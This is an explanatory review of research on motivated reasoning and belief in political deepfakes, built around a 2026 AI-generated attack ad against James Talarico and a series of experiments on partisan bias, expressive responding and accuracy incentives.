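# Motivated reasoning and belief in realistic false media: who checks, who does not, and whether better fakes persuade more people

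## What motivated reasoning is and how belief in a fake is measured

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one the evidence best supports. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists studies that report it on topics including capital punishment, climate change, veganism and video games. It is the usual explanation for why supporters of different parties see the same evidence about a politician and form different beliefs, each favoring their own side.

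Researchers now study motivated reasoning about realistic false media, meaning fabricated or altered video, audio or images that could pass for a genuine recording. A deepfake uses AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. A cheapfake is made without AI, by cutting, slowing or relabeling real footage or by using an impersonator. Researchers ask which people check what they see, and whether a more convincing fake wins new believers or mostly strengthens belief among people who already liked its message.

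### An ad from Texas

A deepfake from the 2026 US campaign raises several questions about what it means to "believe" a fake. In early September, the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the US Senate in Texas, released an ad called "King James" about his opponent, James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator and Presbyterian seminarian. The San Antonio Current reported that the ad was timed for the Republican convention in Dallas. In it, a lifelike, AI-generated Talarico appears to rewrite the Bible. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), which is openly hostile to the ad, gives the fullest description. The fake Talarico declares that "In the beginning, God was nonbinary", mentions six genders, calls Jesus a "radical feminist" and describes himself as "a Christian who hates Christianity". Paxton then comes on screen and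 approves the message.

Talarico never gave this speech, but parts of it draw on things he did say, which makes the ad a harder case than a pure invention. He has said that God is nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender. He has called himself a Christian who hates Christianity while explaining why he keeps returning to the faith, but the ad omits the explanation. The reference to six genders comes from a 2021 legislative debate in which he discussed chromosomal variation. Walker (2026) adds in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that the campaign altered some of his wording.

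A viewer might believe this ad, check it, or change their view of Talarico because of it. These are three different outcomes, and almost any combination of them can occur in the same viewer.

Believing the fake Talarico video could mean taking the footage for a genuine recording or concluding that he holds the views in it. A viewer might recognize the face as synthetic and still conclude, correctly, that he once said God is nonbinary.

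Checking means seeking information beyond the item itself to decide whether it is true, for example by searching or reading a fact-check. Someone who checked "King James" would have learned that the sermon was fake but that some of its most striking lines were close to real quotations. Checking earlier AI ads against Talarico, made by other groups, gave similarly mixed results. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, examined several from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit. One showed him happily singing about "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he had said in an interview that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border. He had said that the border should have a giant welcome mat out front, but in the same sentence he said that it should have a lock on the door. Someone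 who learns that such a video is fake still has to work out how much of its message is true.

A fake's effect on the viewer's opinion of the candidate is separate from whether the viewer believes it. A loyal Paxton voter who decided against Talarico months before could believe all of "King James" without thinking any less of him. An undecided voter could recognize that the video is fake and still like Talarico less. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine whom Walker interviewed, expects that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative emotions behind even in people who know the clip is synthetic.

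Cobler (2026) reports in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* that Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat Texas has elected to the Senate since 1988. His win does not show that the ad failed, because no one knows how Texas would have voted without it. The polls could not show the ad's effect either. The Advocate notes that around the time of the ad's release, one survey had Talarico five points ahead and another had Paxton one point ahead, so even a fairly large effect would have been hard to detect. To measure the effect of a fake, researchers have to run experiments that randomly assign people to see different versions.

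### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), she defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. On her account, both goals work by changing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. Someone with an accuracy goal chooses those that seem most appropriate to the problem, while someone with a directional goal chooses those most likely to lead to the conclusion they want.

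In rough outline, a person engaged in directional reasoning searches memory for support for what they want to believe. The search is lopsided, but they don't notice because they never see what a search in the other direction would have found. In Kunda's example, someone who wants to expect academic success recalls past successes more readily than past failures. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". If the search finds enough to persuade a dispassionate observer, the person draws the conclusion and feels objective about it. Otherwise, they have to give it up.

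This last condition has conflicting implications for fakes. A Republican who would like the Talarico sermon to be real needs some justification for saying so. A polished clip offers much more justification than a jerky one with bad lip movements, so better fakes might mainly persuade people who already want to believe them. But Kunda also held that people often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when they meet strong arguments for them. A flawless video looks like strong evidence, so by that reasoning better fakes should persuade Democrats too. However, viewers who know that AI can fabricate anything can use that as an excuse to reject an unwelcome video, however good it looks. Politicians can use the same excuse to dismiss genuine footage, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Kunda's theory is compatible with all of these effects, so experiments are needed to determine which is largest.

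Kunda's evidence on accuracy goals came largely from experiments that raised the stakes of being wrong without making any one answer more attractive. In work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to justify their beliefs to others gave less undue weight to what they learned first. The expectation reduced bias only when people had it before they saw the information. It had no effect when it came afterwards, even though they had not yet given their judgement. If the same holds for video, a prompt to be careful helps most if it comes before the clip plays. Trying harder does not always help. In one case Kunda cites, people who expected to justify themselves let uninformative details sway their predictions more than other people did.

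Hutmacher and colleagues treat the two goals as separate, so a person can care a great deal about accuracy and also badly want a certain answer. Like most researchers now, they use "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal is stronger. Researchers can't observe that goal directly, so in political experiments they usually infer it from party. A claim is congenial if it flatters the side a person identifies with or damages the other side, and uncongenial if it embarrasses the person's own side. "King James" is congenial to Republicans and uncongenial to Democrats. But party is an imperfect measure of what someone wants to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues point to conservatives who strongly favour climate policies, and a Republican who strongly dislikes Paxton would be a similar exception.

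### Other reasons for a partisan gap

Suppose a survey found that 31% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats believed the Talarico sermon was a real recording (these figures are invented). Motivated reasoning would explain the gap, but so would at least three other things.

The oldest alternative to motivated reasoning as an explanation is that people start with different information. In the 1970s, Kunda recounts, critics argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. They said people reached self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Texas Republicans, for example, may have seen many more clips of Talarico on God and gender than Texas Democrats had. Someone who has heard him say that God is nonbinary could believe a clip in which he says it again without wanting it to be real.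 Experimenters can address this problem by randomly assigning people to sides, so that both sides start with the same information.

Inattention could also produce a gap in belief between the two sides. People scrolling through a feed may never ask themselves whether a clip is real. If they answer a survey based on what sounds familiar, and different things have become familiar on each side, their answers will differ even though nobody reasoned about the clip. Kunda's review offers some indirect support, since it describes experiments in which time pressure made several biases worse. Getting people to think harder could help separate inattention from motivation, because inattentive people should become more accurate, while people with a strong directional goal might use the extra thought to find better excuses for believing what they want.

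Some answers may also be insincere. Expressive responding means showing loyalty to one's side by giving a survey answer one does not believe. For example, a Democrat might suspect that the sermon is real but still tick "fake". Researchers test for this by paying people for correct answers.

These causes can all operate at once, and Hutmacher and colleagues still list how to tell motivated reasoning from other sources of bias as an open question. The difference matters in practice because each cause calls for a different response. Better information should help people who lack it, and a reminder to think should help people who weren't thinking, but neither will do much for someone who is looking for a reason to believe the fake. People who answer insincerely don't need help, because they never believed it.

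### Sensitivity and threshold

The share of people who call a fake "real" depends on both their truth sensitivity and their acceptance threshold. Truth sensitivity is how well a person tells true items from false ones, measured separately from how readily they say "true". The acceptance threshold is how much apparent evidence the person needs before calling an item true. Psychologists separate the two using signal detection theory, which they adopted in the 1950s from work on radar. The theory assumes that every clip leaves a viewer with some impression of how genuine it looks, and that the viewer says "real" when the impression is strong enough.

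In this invented example, a clip's apparent genuineness varies from viewer to viewer along a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for a crude fake, 1 for a better fake and 2 for a genuine recording. Viewers accept a clip when its apparent genuineness exceeds 0.5 if they find it congenial, or 1.0 if they find it uncongenial. With mean *m* and threshold *t*, the share who accept is Φ(*m* − *t*), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below a value. The crude fake is accepted by Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of viewers who find it congenial and Φ(−1.0), or 16%, of those who don't. For the better fake, these shares rise to Φ(0.5), or 69%, and Φ(0), or 50%.

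| Clip (invented numbers) | Mean apparent genuineness | Accept it if congenial | Accept it if uncongenial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude fake | 0 | 31% | 16% |
| Better fake | 1 | 69% | 50% |
| Genuine recording | 2 | 93% | 84% |

In these units, truth sensitivity is the distance between the mean for genuine clips and the mean for fakes. It is 2 for the crude fake and 1 for the better one, so all viewers are worse at telling the better fake from genuine clips. An experimenter sees only the percentages, but can calculate truth sensitivity by converting each one to its position on the bell curve and subtracting the position for fakes from the position for genuine clips. With the crude fake, this gives 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 for congenial clips and 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2 for uncongenial ones. Viewers are therefore equally good at telling real from fake whether the clip helps or hurts their side, and the whole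 partisan gap comes from the threshold.

The calculation needs genuine clips as well as fakes, because a viewer who calls everything fake gets a perfect score on a test that contains only fakes, despite having no truth sensitivity. Genuine clips also make it possible to measure how often viewers with a strict threshold reject real recordings. In the example, viewers wrongly reject 16% of real recordings when these are uncongenial and 7% when they are congenial.

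A gap in thresholds does not prove motivation, since prior information can also move the threshold. A viewer with good reason to expect such remarks from Talarico is right to require less evidence of them. Loyal but insincere answers look much the same in the data, because a person who ticks "fake" out of solidarity will do so for real clips too. Inattention is easier to distinguish because it should mostly lower truth sensitivity.

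### Broad persuasion and reinforcement

In the invented example, replacing the crude fake with the better one raised acceptance by 38 percentage points where the clip was congenial and by 34 where it was uncongenial. This is broad persuasion, in which a better fake raises belief on both political sides. In reinforcement, a better fake raises belief only, or mainly, among people who already favour its message, for example from 31% to 69% on one side while the other side stays at 16%. The model would produce reinforcement only if viewers on the unmoved side raised their threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 when the fake improved, or did not perceive the improvement at all.

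The two patterns can produce the same average effect. In an evenly split electorate, reinforcement raises acceptance by 38 points on one side and not at all on the other, an average of 19. If the thresholds are the original ones and the better fake is only somewhat better, with a mean of 0.55, acceptance rises from 31% to 52% on one side and from 16% to 33% on the other. Those rises of 21 and 17 points also average 19. A researcher who reported only the average would not show whether the better fake raised belief by similar amounts on both sides or only on one.

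Reinforcement and broad persuasion differ in the interaction, which is the effect of quality on one side minus its effect on the other. The interaction here is 38 points under reinforcement and 4 points under broad persuasion.

Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. With two sides of equal size, the margin of error on the interaction is twice the margin on the average effect, so an experiment needs about four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence for broad persuasion.

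The starting percentages also matter. If the threshold for uncongenial clips were 3 instead of 1, the better fake would lift acceptance on that side from about 0.1% to about 2%. That is reinforcement by any reasonable reading, even though the improvement would have made the clip look equally more genuine to both sides. Viewers on that side would have registered the better quality, but most would have been too far from accepting the clip for it to change their answer. A still better fake might persuade them, but it would not persuade people who had disregarded the improvement altogether.

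### How common such fakes are

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in *What's the harm?* (October 2026) that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything it fact-checks. Fact-checkers choose what to look into, so the share of such content in what people actually see could be quite different.

Much of this material looks fairly harmless. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint report with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. It rated 94 of them as substantively false or misleading. Only 46 of the 112 items (41%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms such as social unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and the other 66 had very limited potential or none. Full Fact describes the collection as a snapshot,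 so the 41% may not hold for AI fakes in general. The ratings come from a model of risk and do not measure how many people believed an item or acted on it.

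## Randomly assigned teams: is partisan belief caused by motivation or by different information?

Democrats and Republicans differ in both what they know and what they want to believe, so a partisan gap in their answers could come from either or both. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this problem by giving people a new side to support.

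### Team Spain and Team Greece

The researchers recruited American adults online and gave them a sham personality test. Regardless of their answers, participants were randomly assigned to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements flattered Spain, such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece", and others flattered Greece. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* (2026) mentions over 600 participants, and the full paper covers two experiments with a total of 1,411 people.

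Random assignment breaks the link between the side people are on and what they already know. Some participants will have known more about Spain and others more about Greece, but chance divides them roughly evenly between the teams, so Team Spain as a group knows about as much about Spain as Team Greece does. If the teams still judge the statements differently, the difference must come from something that happened after the assignment.

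People had a lower acceptance threshold for statements that favored their team than for uncongenial ones, so a member of Team Spain needed less convincing to accept a claim in Spain's favor. This made team members more willing to believe flattering statements, whether true or false, and more willing to reject truths that flattered the other country. As in the invented Talarico example, the threshold can shift this way without any loss of truth sensitivity.

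Hubeny and colleagues attribute the shift to identity protection, the wish to defend one's own group. This is a natural reading, but the experiment is stronger evidence against the information explanation than for any particular motive. Random assignment equalizes what people know, but joining a team may still affect what they recall. Someone who has just joined Team Spain, for example, may start recalling Spanish achievements. Kunda argues that motivated reasoning works through this kind of one-sided memory search, but it could also happen because the person has just been thinking about Spain. Some participants may also have guessed that they were supposed to back their team and answered accordingly.

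The experiment also can't show how much of the gap between real parties comes from different information, because its design removes that cause. It shows only that a gap can arise when both sides have the same information. Outside the laboratory, prior knowledge seems to matter a good deal. For *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation*, researchers asked 38 Australians to collect examples of political misinformation during the 2025 federal election and explain how they had recognized each one. The most common explanation, given for 28% of the 254 examples, was that the claim contradicted something they already knew. Perceived bias came second, at 22%.

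Members of real parties can also differ in truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of experiments on news headlines, reports that Republican participants were considerably worse at this than Democratic ones, and slightly readier to call any headline true. Motivated reasoning that only shifts the threshold for calling a headline true would not produce the difference in sensitivity, which may reflect what the two groups had read before or which headlines the researchers chose.

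### Does thinking harder help?

The partisan gap might also come from inattention. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, argued that people fall for fake news mostly because they fail to think about it, and that those who do think are better at spotting it whichever side it favors. The legal scholar Dan Kahan had instead proposed that people use their reasoning ability to defend their group's positions, so the best reasoners should be the most polarized. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that he and others had evidence for this on climate change and gun control, where people more inclined to think analytically are more politically divided.

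If Kahan is right, reflective people should be more likely than others to believe fake news that suits their politics, because they are better at finding reasons to believe it, whereas if Pennycook and Rand are right, they should be less likely to.

Pennycook and Rand measured how reflective people were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In the first of two studies, in January 2017, 802 people took a seven-item version of the test and rated the accuracy of 15 true and 15 false headlines, shown as Facebook posts with a picture. A third of the headlines appealed to Democrats, a third to Republicans, and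 the rest were nonpolitical.

The table shows how test scores correlate with people's accuracy ratings of fake headlines and with their discernment, which is how much more accurate they rated real headlines than fake ones.

| Who rated which headlines | Correlation with belief in the fakes | Correlation with discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, congenial | −0.25 | 0.28 |
| Clinton supporters, uncongenial | −0.16 | 0.10 |
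| Trump supporters, congenial | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Trump supporters, uncongenial | −0.12 | 0.23 |

Kahan's view predicts a positive correlation between reflection and belief in congenial fakes, but neither group shows one. More reflective Clinton supporters were clearly less likely to believe fakes that favored their side. For Trump supporters, the correlation is too small to distinguish from zero, so the study shows only that reflection did not increase their belief in such fakes. Discernment rose with reflection in all four rows of the table. Across all participants and headlines, the correlation was 0.27, so test scores account for about 7% of the variation in discernment. It fell only slightly, to 0.24, when Pennycook and Rand left out headlines that people remembered seeing before.

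They also found that people were better at telling real headlines from fake ones when the headlines were congenial, and took this as further evidence against motivated reasoning. But discernment is a poor measure of partisan bias. If a Clinton supporter rates every pro-Democratic headline one point higher than she otherwise would, whether it is real or fake, her discernment stays the same, because the extra point cancels out when the fake ratings are subtracted from the real ones. Hubeny and colleagues found this kind of bias in their teams.

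*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2026), a later paper by Hubeny, Gawronski and their colleagues, measured the two things separately. It compared 15 personal traits with people's truth sensitivity, their acceptance threshold and their bias towards their own side. One study used real political misinformation and the other used misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. More reflective people had higher truth sensitivity, as Pennycook and Rand would expect. Bias towards one's own side explained a considerable part of who believed the misinformation, but it had no robust link with reflection or any of the other traits. So reflective people seem to be better at telling true from false but about as partisan as everyone else. These results go against both Kahan's prediction and the idea that laziness explains the partisan gap. However, a person's bias was calculated as the difference between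 two estimated thresholds, which makes it a noisy measure that could hide a weak correlation.

Kahan could still be right about climate change and guns. One of the fake headlines in *Lazy, not biased* said that Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night and "Got Physical With Mook and Podesta", two of her senior campaign staff. Most people would doubt this after a moment's thought, and even a clever partisan would struggle to defend it. Arguments about climate policy leave much more room for skilled excuses. Pennycook and Rand found that reflective people rated implausible headlines as less accurate and plausible ones as more accurate. If that holds for video, reflection should protect people well against fakes with an absurd message, but much less against those in which a politician says something believable.

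### The prior-beliefs objection

In 2020, Ben Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made another objection to evidence of polarization among real partisans. People who start from different beliefs can reach different conclusions about the same evidence without treating it in a biased way.

Suppose a message comes from one of two sources. One always tells the truth, the other always lies, and each is equally likely to have sent it. The message makes a claim that a reader already thinks has probability *p* of being true. In the reader's eyes, the honest source would make this claim with probability *p* and the lying source with probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in light of evidence, the chance that the message came from the honest source is

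*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)) = *p*.

A reader who was 80% sure of the claim should therefore trust the message at 80%, and one who was 20% sure should trust it at 20%. Their trust differs by 60 percentage points even though both followed the same rule and neither cared about the answer.

The objection weakens much of the older evidence for motivated reasoning, including evidence that reflective people are more polarized. If two political opponents carefully compare a new claim with what they already believe, they will end up further apart than two careless opponents would. Trust in sources can have a similar effect. In *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, Millar attributes much belief in misinformation to people's greater trust in members of their own party, and disputes the usual explanations of why such beliefs are irrational.

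Even if partisans reason correctly from their prior beliefs, motivated reasoning may have produced those beliefs. A Republican may believe that crime rose under Barack Obama because of years of trusting welcome news and dismissing the rest. To detect motivated reasoning among real partisans, a researcher needs a situation in which the correct answer does not depend on prior beliefs.

### A message with nothing to learn from it

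Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, created such a situation by setting *p* at one half for everyone. One question was about the US murder and manslaughter rate. Participants learned that it was 54 per million in 2008, before Obama took office, and guessed the rate in 2016. Thaler asked for their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. The bonus rewarded them for giving it honestly.

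Each participant then saw a message saying that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to state the probability that it was True News.

An unbiased reader learns nothing about the source from this message. Someone who guessed 50 thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 50 as below it, so "greater than 50" and "less than 50" are each as likely to come from True News as from Fake News. The same is true for someone who guessed 90, so Republicans and Democrats who start with completely different beliefs about crime should still trust the two messages equally. But a Republican who wants the rate to have risen under Obama may trust "greater than" more, and a Democrat "less than".

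Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It covered nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination. Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 627 preferred the Democrats and 270 the Republicans. Thaler excluded the 90 who had no preference from most of the analysis.

On average, people thought a message that favored their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that went against it. With a standard error of 0.6 points, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared clearly on eight of the nine topics, and Thaler found it again in a preregistered replication a year later. The gap was larger among stronger partisans. Thaler's estimates imply about 4 points for someone who rated the two parties almost equally and about 14 for someone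 who rated them at opposite ends of the scale. Compared with messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, people trusted favorable messages about 4 points more and unfavorable ones about 5 points less, so the bias worked in both directions.

On the political topics, participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. This follows from the design. If someone's guess was too high, the True News message was that the answer was lower, and the Fake News message was that it was higher. People's errors tend to lean toward the answer they would prefer, so they often liked the false message better. On neutral topics, where people had no reason to prefer a higher or lower answer, they did not trust Fake News more.

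The experiment's weak point is that it relies on each guess being the participant's true median. If Republicans understated their beliefs about crime, a "greater than" message would be informative to them and they would be right to trust it. This could happen if they answered in a hurry and then thought again on the next page. Thaler found no sign that people spent longer on welcome messages (14.6 seconds on average, against 14.8 for unwelcome ones). The results were also similar when a guess lay exactly halfway between the participant's upper and lower bounds, which suggests that lopsided beliefs did not cause the effect.

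Participants might also have answered to show support for their party rather than to say what they thought. Half of them could revise their guess after seeing the message, and they moved it in their party's direction more often than in the opposite direction. Thaler argues that people who were only showing support would have given their preferred answer the first time and had no reason to move further. This argument is fairly persuasive, although a determined supporter could use the second guess to show support again.

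### Real parties and realistic video

Thaler's results largely answer the complaint that Team Spain and Team Greece are too trivial to tell us about politics. Thaler used real parties and made prior information irrelevant, whereas Hubeny and colleagues made it equal by inventing the sides. Both found that people judged claims in favor of their own side more leniently. Motivation therefore probably contributes to the gap between Republicans and Democrats, though neither experiment shows how much of the gap it explains.

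The effect could well be stronger in a campaign than in a quiz about Spain. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, ran two survey experiments in which both congenial and uncongenial information persuaded partisans when nothing had aroused their emotions. When Kim randomly made some of them feel adversarial, they dismissed more of the uncongenial information and disagreed more after considering it than before. People see attack ads like "King James" in similarly hostile conditions. But calming people down may not remove the bias. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, describes a study in which techniques for managing emotions did not narrow the partisan divide over fact-checks.

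Unlike Team Spain, real parties also stand for something. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* points out that party loyalty and political values are so closely linked in the United States that it is hard to tell which one people are defending. A Texas Democrat might reject the fake Talarico sermon out of loyalty to the party, or because the ad offends their beliefs about gender and religion. The team experiment isolates loyalty, so it may understate the combined effect of both motives.

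Whether these findings apply to video is much less certain. Hubeny and colleagues used written statements, Thaler used one-line messages, and Pennycook and Rand used headlines with a still picture. Van Bavel and Pereira's *The Partisan Brain* cites research suggesting that partisanship can alter even perceptual judgments. If so, a fake video might look more genuine to people who like its message. The usual kind of experiment would not reveal this, because if all congenial clips, real or fake, looked a little more genuine, the percentages would be the same as if viewers had lowered their threshold for accepting them.

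A larger difference is that video usually carries its own evidence, while Thaler's messages carried none. In Thaler's model, a person's trust in a message, expressed as log-odds, is the sum of their starting belief, the weight of the evidence and the effect of the motive. A 9-point gap around the middle of the scale means that the motive makes one side's odds about 1.45 times the other's. Suppose a clip is good enough to make a neutral viewer 95% sure that it is genuine. With the same motive, one side would be about 96% sure and the other about 94%. The gap would shrink to 2 points, and a better fake would persuade both parties almost equally. This assumes that the motive stays the same as the evidence improves, which Thaler did not test.

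It also depends on viewers treating a realistic picture as evidence. If they know that AI can produce a flawless video of anyone saying anything, such a video is no longer much evidence that the event happened. They are then close to the position of Thaler's participants, who could not tell from a message whether its source was honest. Some will judge by what they already know about the politician, and others will believe what they want to be true.

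Viewers might also become stricter about everything, which would move the partisan gap from fakes to genuine recordings. In the invented example from the previous section, suppose that the thresholds rise to 2.0 for congenial clips and 2.5 for uncongenial ones. Only about 2% of viewers then accept the crude fake when it is congenial and 1% when it is not, but 50% accept a genuine recording when it is congenial and 31% when it is not. Some evidence suggests that people already behave like this with text. Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes an experiment in which partisan bias was stronger for real news than for fake news. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, likewise conclude that rejecting unwelcome truths is a bigger problem than accepting welcome falsehoods.

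## Paying partisans to answer accurately: do they believe what they say?

Opinion surveys count anyone who marks a damaging clip as "real" as a believer, even if the person chose that answer only to show partisan loyalty. If this behavior, called expressive responding, produced most of the partisan gap, surveys would greatly exaggerate how many people believe fakes. Researchers have tried to measure it by asking questions that hardly anyone could sincerely get wrong and by paying people for correct answers.

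### Which photo has more people?

On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency, in January 2017, his press secretary said the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. Over the next two days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults about a picture of each crowd. They reported the survey in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017) and published the full study in 2018.

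Half the participants had to say which picture came from which inauguration. Among Trump voters, 41% got this wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of people who had not voted. Many of these errors could be honest, since someone who had never seen the pictures might assume that their own candidate drew the bigger crowd. The other half answered a simpler question: "Which photo has more people?" Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the emptier picture, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters.

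Schaffner and Luks conclude that these Trump voters gave an answer they knew to be false. If the nonvoters' 3% is the normal rate of careless mistakes, about 12% of Trump voters did so, while 85% reported what they saw. Some of the 12% may have recognized the pictures, believed the press secretary and answered with what they sincerely thought about the real crowds, knowing that the photos showed otherwise.

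*Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* (Ross and Levy, 2023) repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same pattern, but a smaller effect. It surveyed 1,018 people in October 2019, according to *Expressive responding* (Dolan, 2024). Strong Republicans chose the wrong picture more often than people who only leaned Republican. People who chose it were also more likely to agree that Obama is the Antichrist, so some of the strangest beliefs reported in surveys may be expressive too. The pictures can't reveal expressive responding among Democrats, because the correct answer already favors their side.

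Dolan also describes a study of behavior outside surveys. It found that many Trump supporters in Florida repeated Trump's attacks on mail-in voting but kept voting by mail, and misreported how they had voted and how they planned to vote.

The photo method works only when the truth is plain to see. Some Texans who called the fake Talarico sermon real may not have been able to tell it was fake, so measuring their sincerity requires another method.

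### What a payment can reveal

Paying for correct answers makes it costly to say something one doesn't believe. Suppose a woman thinks a congenial claim has probability *p* of being true. Supporting her side is worth *e* to her, and a right answer earns her *d* more than a wrong one. She will call the claim true if *pd* + *e* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, which means whenever

*p* > ½ − *e*/(2*d*).

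A partisan who values showing loyalty to her side at 10 cents will call every claim that suits her side true if a correct answer earns nothing. If a correct answer earns 20 cents, she will call such a claim true whenever she thinks it is at least 25% likely to be. At $3 the cutoff rises to about 48%, so she admits nearly all her doubts. A small payment can therefore leave much insincerity undetected.

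Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested the effect of paying for correct answers in nationally representative samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. They asked for figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to discourage people from looking them up. Some participants received $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in the congenial direction minus the percentage wrong in the uncongenial one. The bias was 39.6 − 28.1 = 11.5 points without payment and 34.8 − 28.7 = 6.1 points with it, so slightly more than half remained.

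John Bullock and colleagues published similar experiments in the same journal that year. According to Prior and colleagues, payment cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. The gap shrank further when Bullock's team also paid people for admitting they didn't know, which suggests that some of the remaining answers that favored people's own party were guesses.

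These reductions do not show that half of all partisan answers are lies, because payment can also make people think more carefully. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may guess that it is high because a Republican is president. If paid for accuracy, she may think again and use a less partisan rule, even though her first answer was honest. In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues gave a third of participants no payment but told them that accuracy was really important. Bias was 3.4 points in this group and 3.8 in the paid group, compared with 9.9 in the group that got neither treatment. A polite request seems unlikely to persuade as many determined liars as $2 an answer, so part of the effect probably came from more careful thought. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the survey could have missed a moderate difference between the two treatments.

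Among people who received neither treatment, those who knew more about politics were more biased. Payment or the appeal removed this pattern, apparently because the more knowledgeable people had better information that they weren't using or reporting. Some of the evidence that knowledgeable people are more polarized may therefore reflect how they answer surveys.

Later work has mostly found smaller effects. Matthew Graham reanalyzed 44 studies covering 242 survey questions. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, treatments designed to reduce expressive responding shrank partisan bias by about 25% on average. They did not work better on strong partisans or educated people, although the usual explanations predict that they would. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, also consider the evidence for insincerity on divisive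 matters limited and ambiguous. An eight-wave survey around the 2020 US election also suggests that people's answers are sincere. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from Northwestern's CCPP, concludes that they do.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

Most of these experiments used economic statistics, familiar rumors or headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked. Some people know the right answers to such questions, and money gives them a reason to say them. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that payment would have less effect on answers about claims people had never seen. They took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, summarized each in a tweet-length message, and altered half of the messages to contradict the findings. Across three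 studies, 1,344 liberal and conservative Americans judged the messages.

In Study 1, 350 workers on Mechanical Turk decided whether to "share" each message as true or "discard" it as false. Half received a flat $1.50. The others received $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct decision, minus 10 cents for each wrong one. Study 2 repeated this with 402 people from Prolific, another site for paid research, and raised the gain or loss to $1.50 per decision. A correct decision therefore earned $3 more than a wrong one, a larger difference than in earlier experiments.

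The table gives the percentage of messages that participants called true, and the share of the partisan gap that remained with payment.

| Messages | Unpaid: congenial | Unpaid: uncongenial | Paid: congenial | Paid: uncongenial | Gap surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, false | 52.1 | 26.2 | 41.8 | 25.2 | 64% |
| Study 1, true | 68.1 | 40.0 | 65.8 | 46.5 | 69% |
| Study 2, false | 51.2 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 22.5 | 71% |
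| Study 2, true | 63.1 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 38.6 | 85% |

For false messages in Study 1, the gap was 52.1 − 26.2 = 25.9 points without payment and 41.8 − 25.2 = 16.6 points with it, so 64% of the gap remained. Payment made people less likely to accept congenial falsehoods and more likely to accept uncongenial truths, the cases where loyalty and truth conflicted, but hardly changed their other answers.

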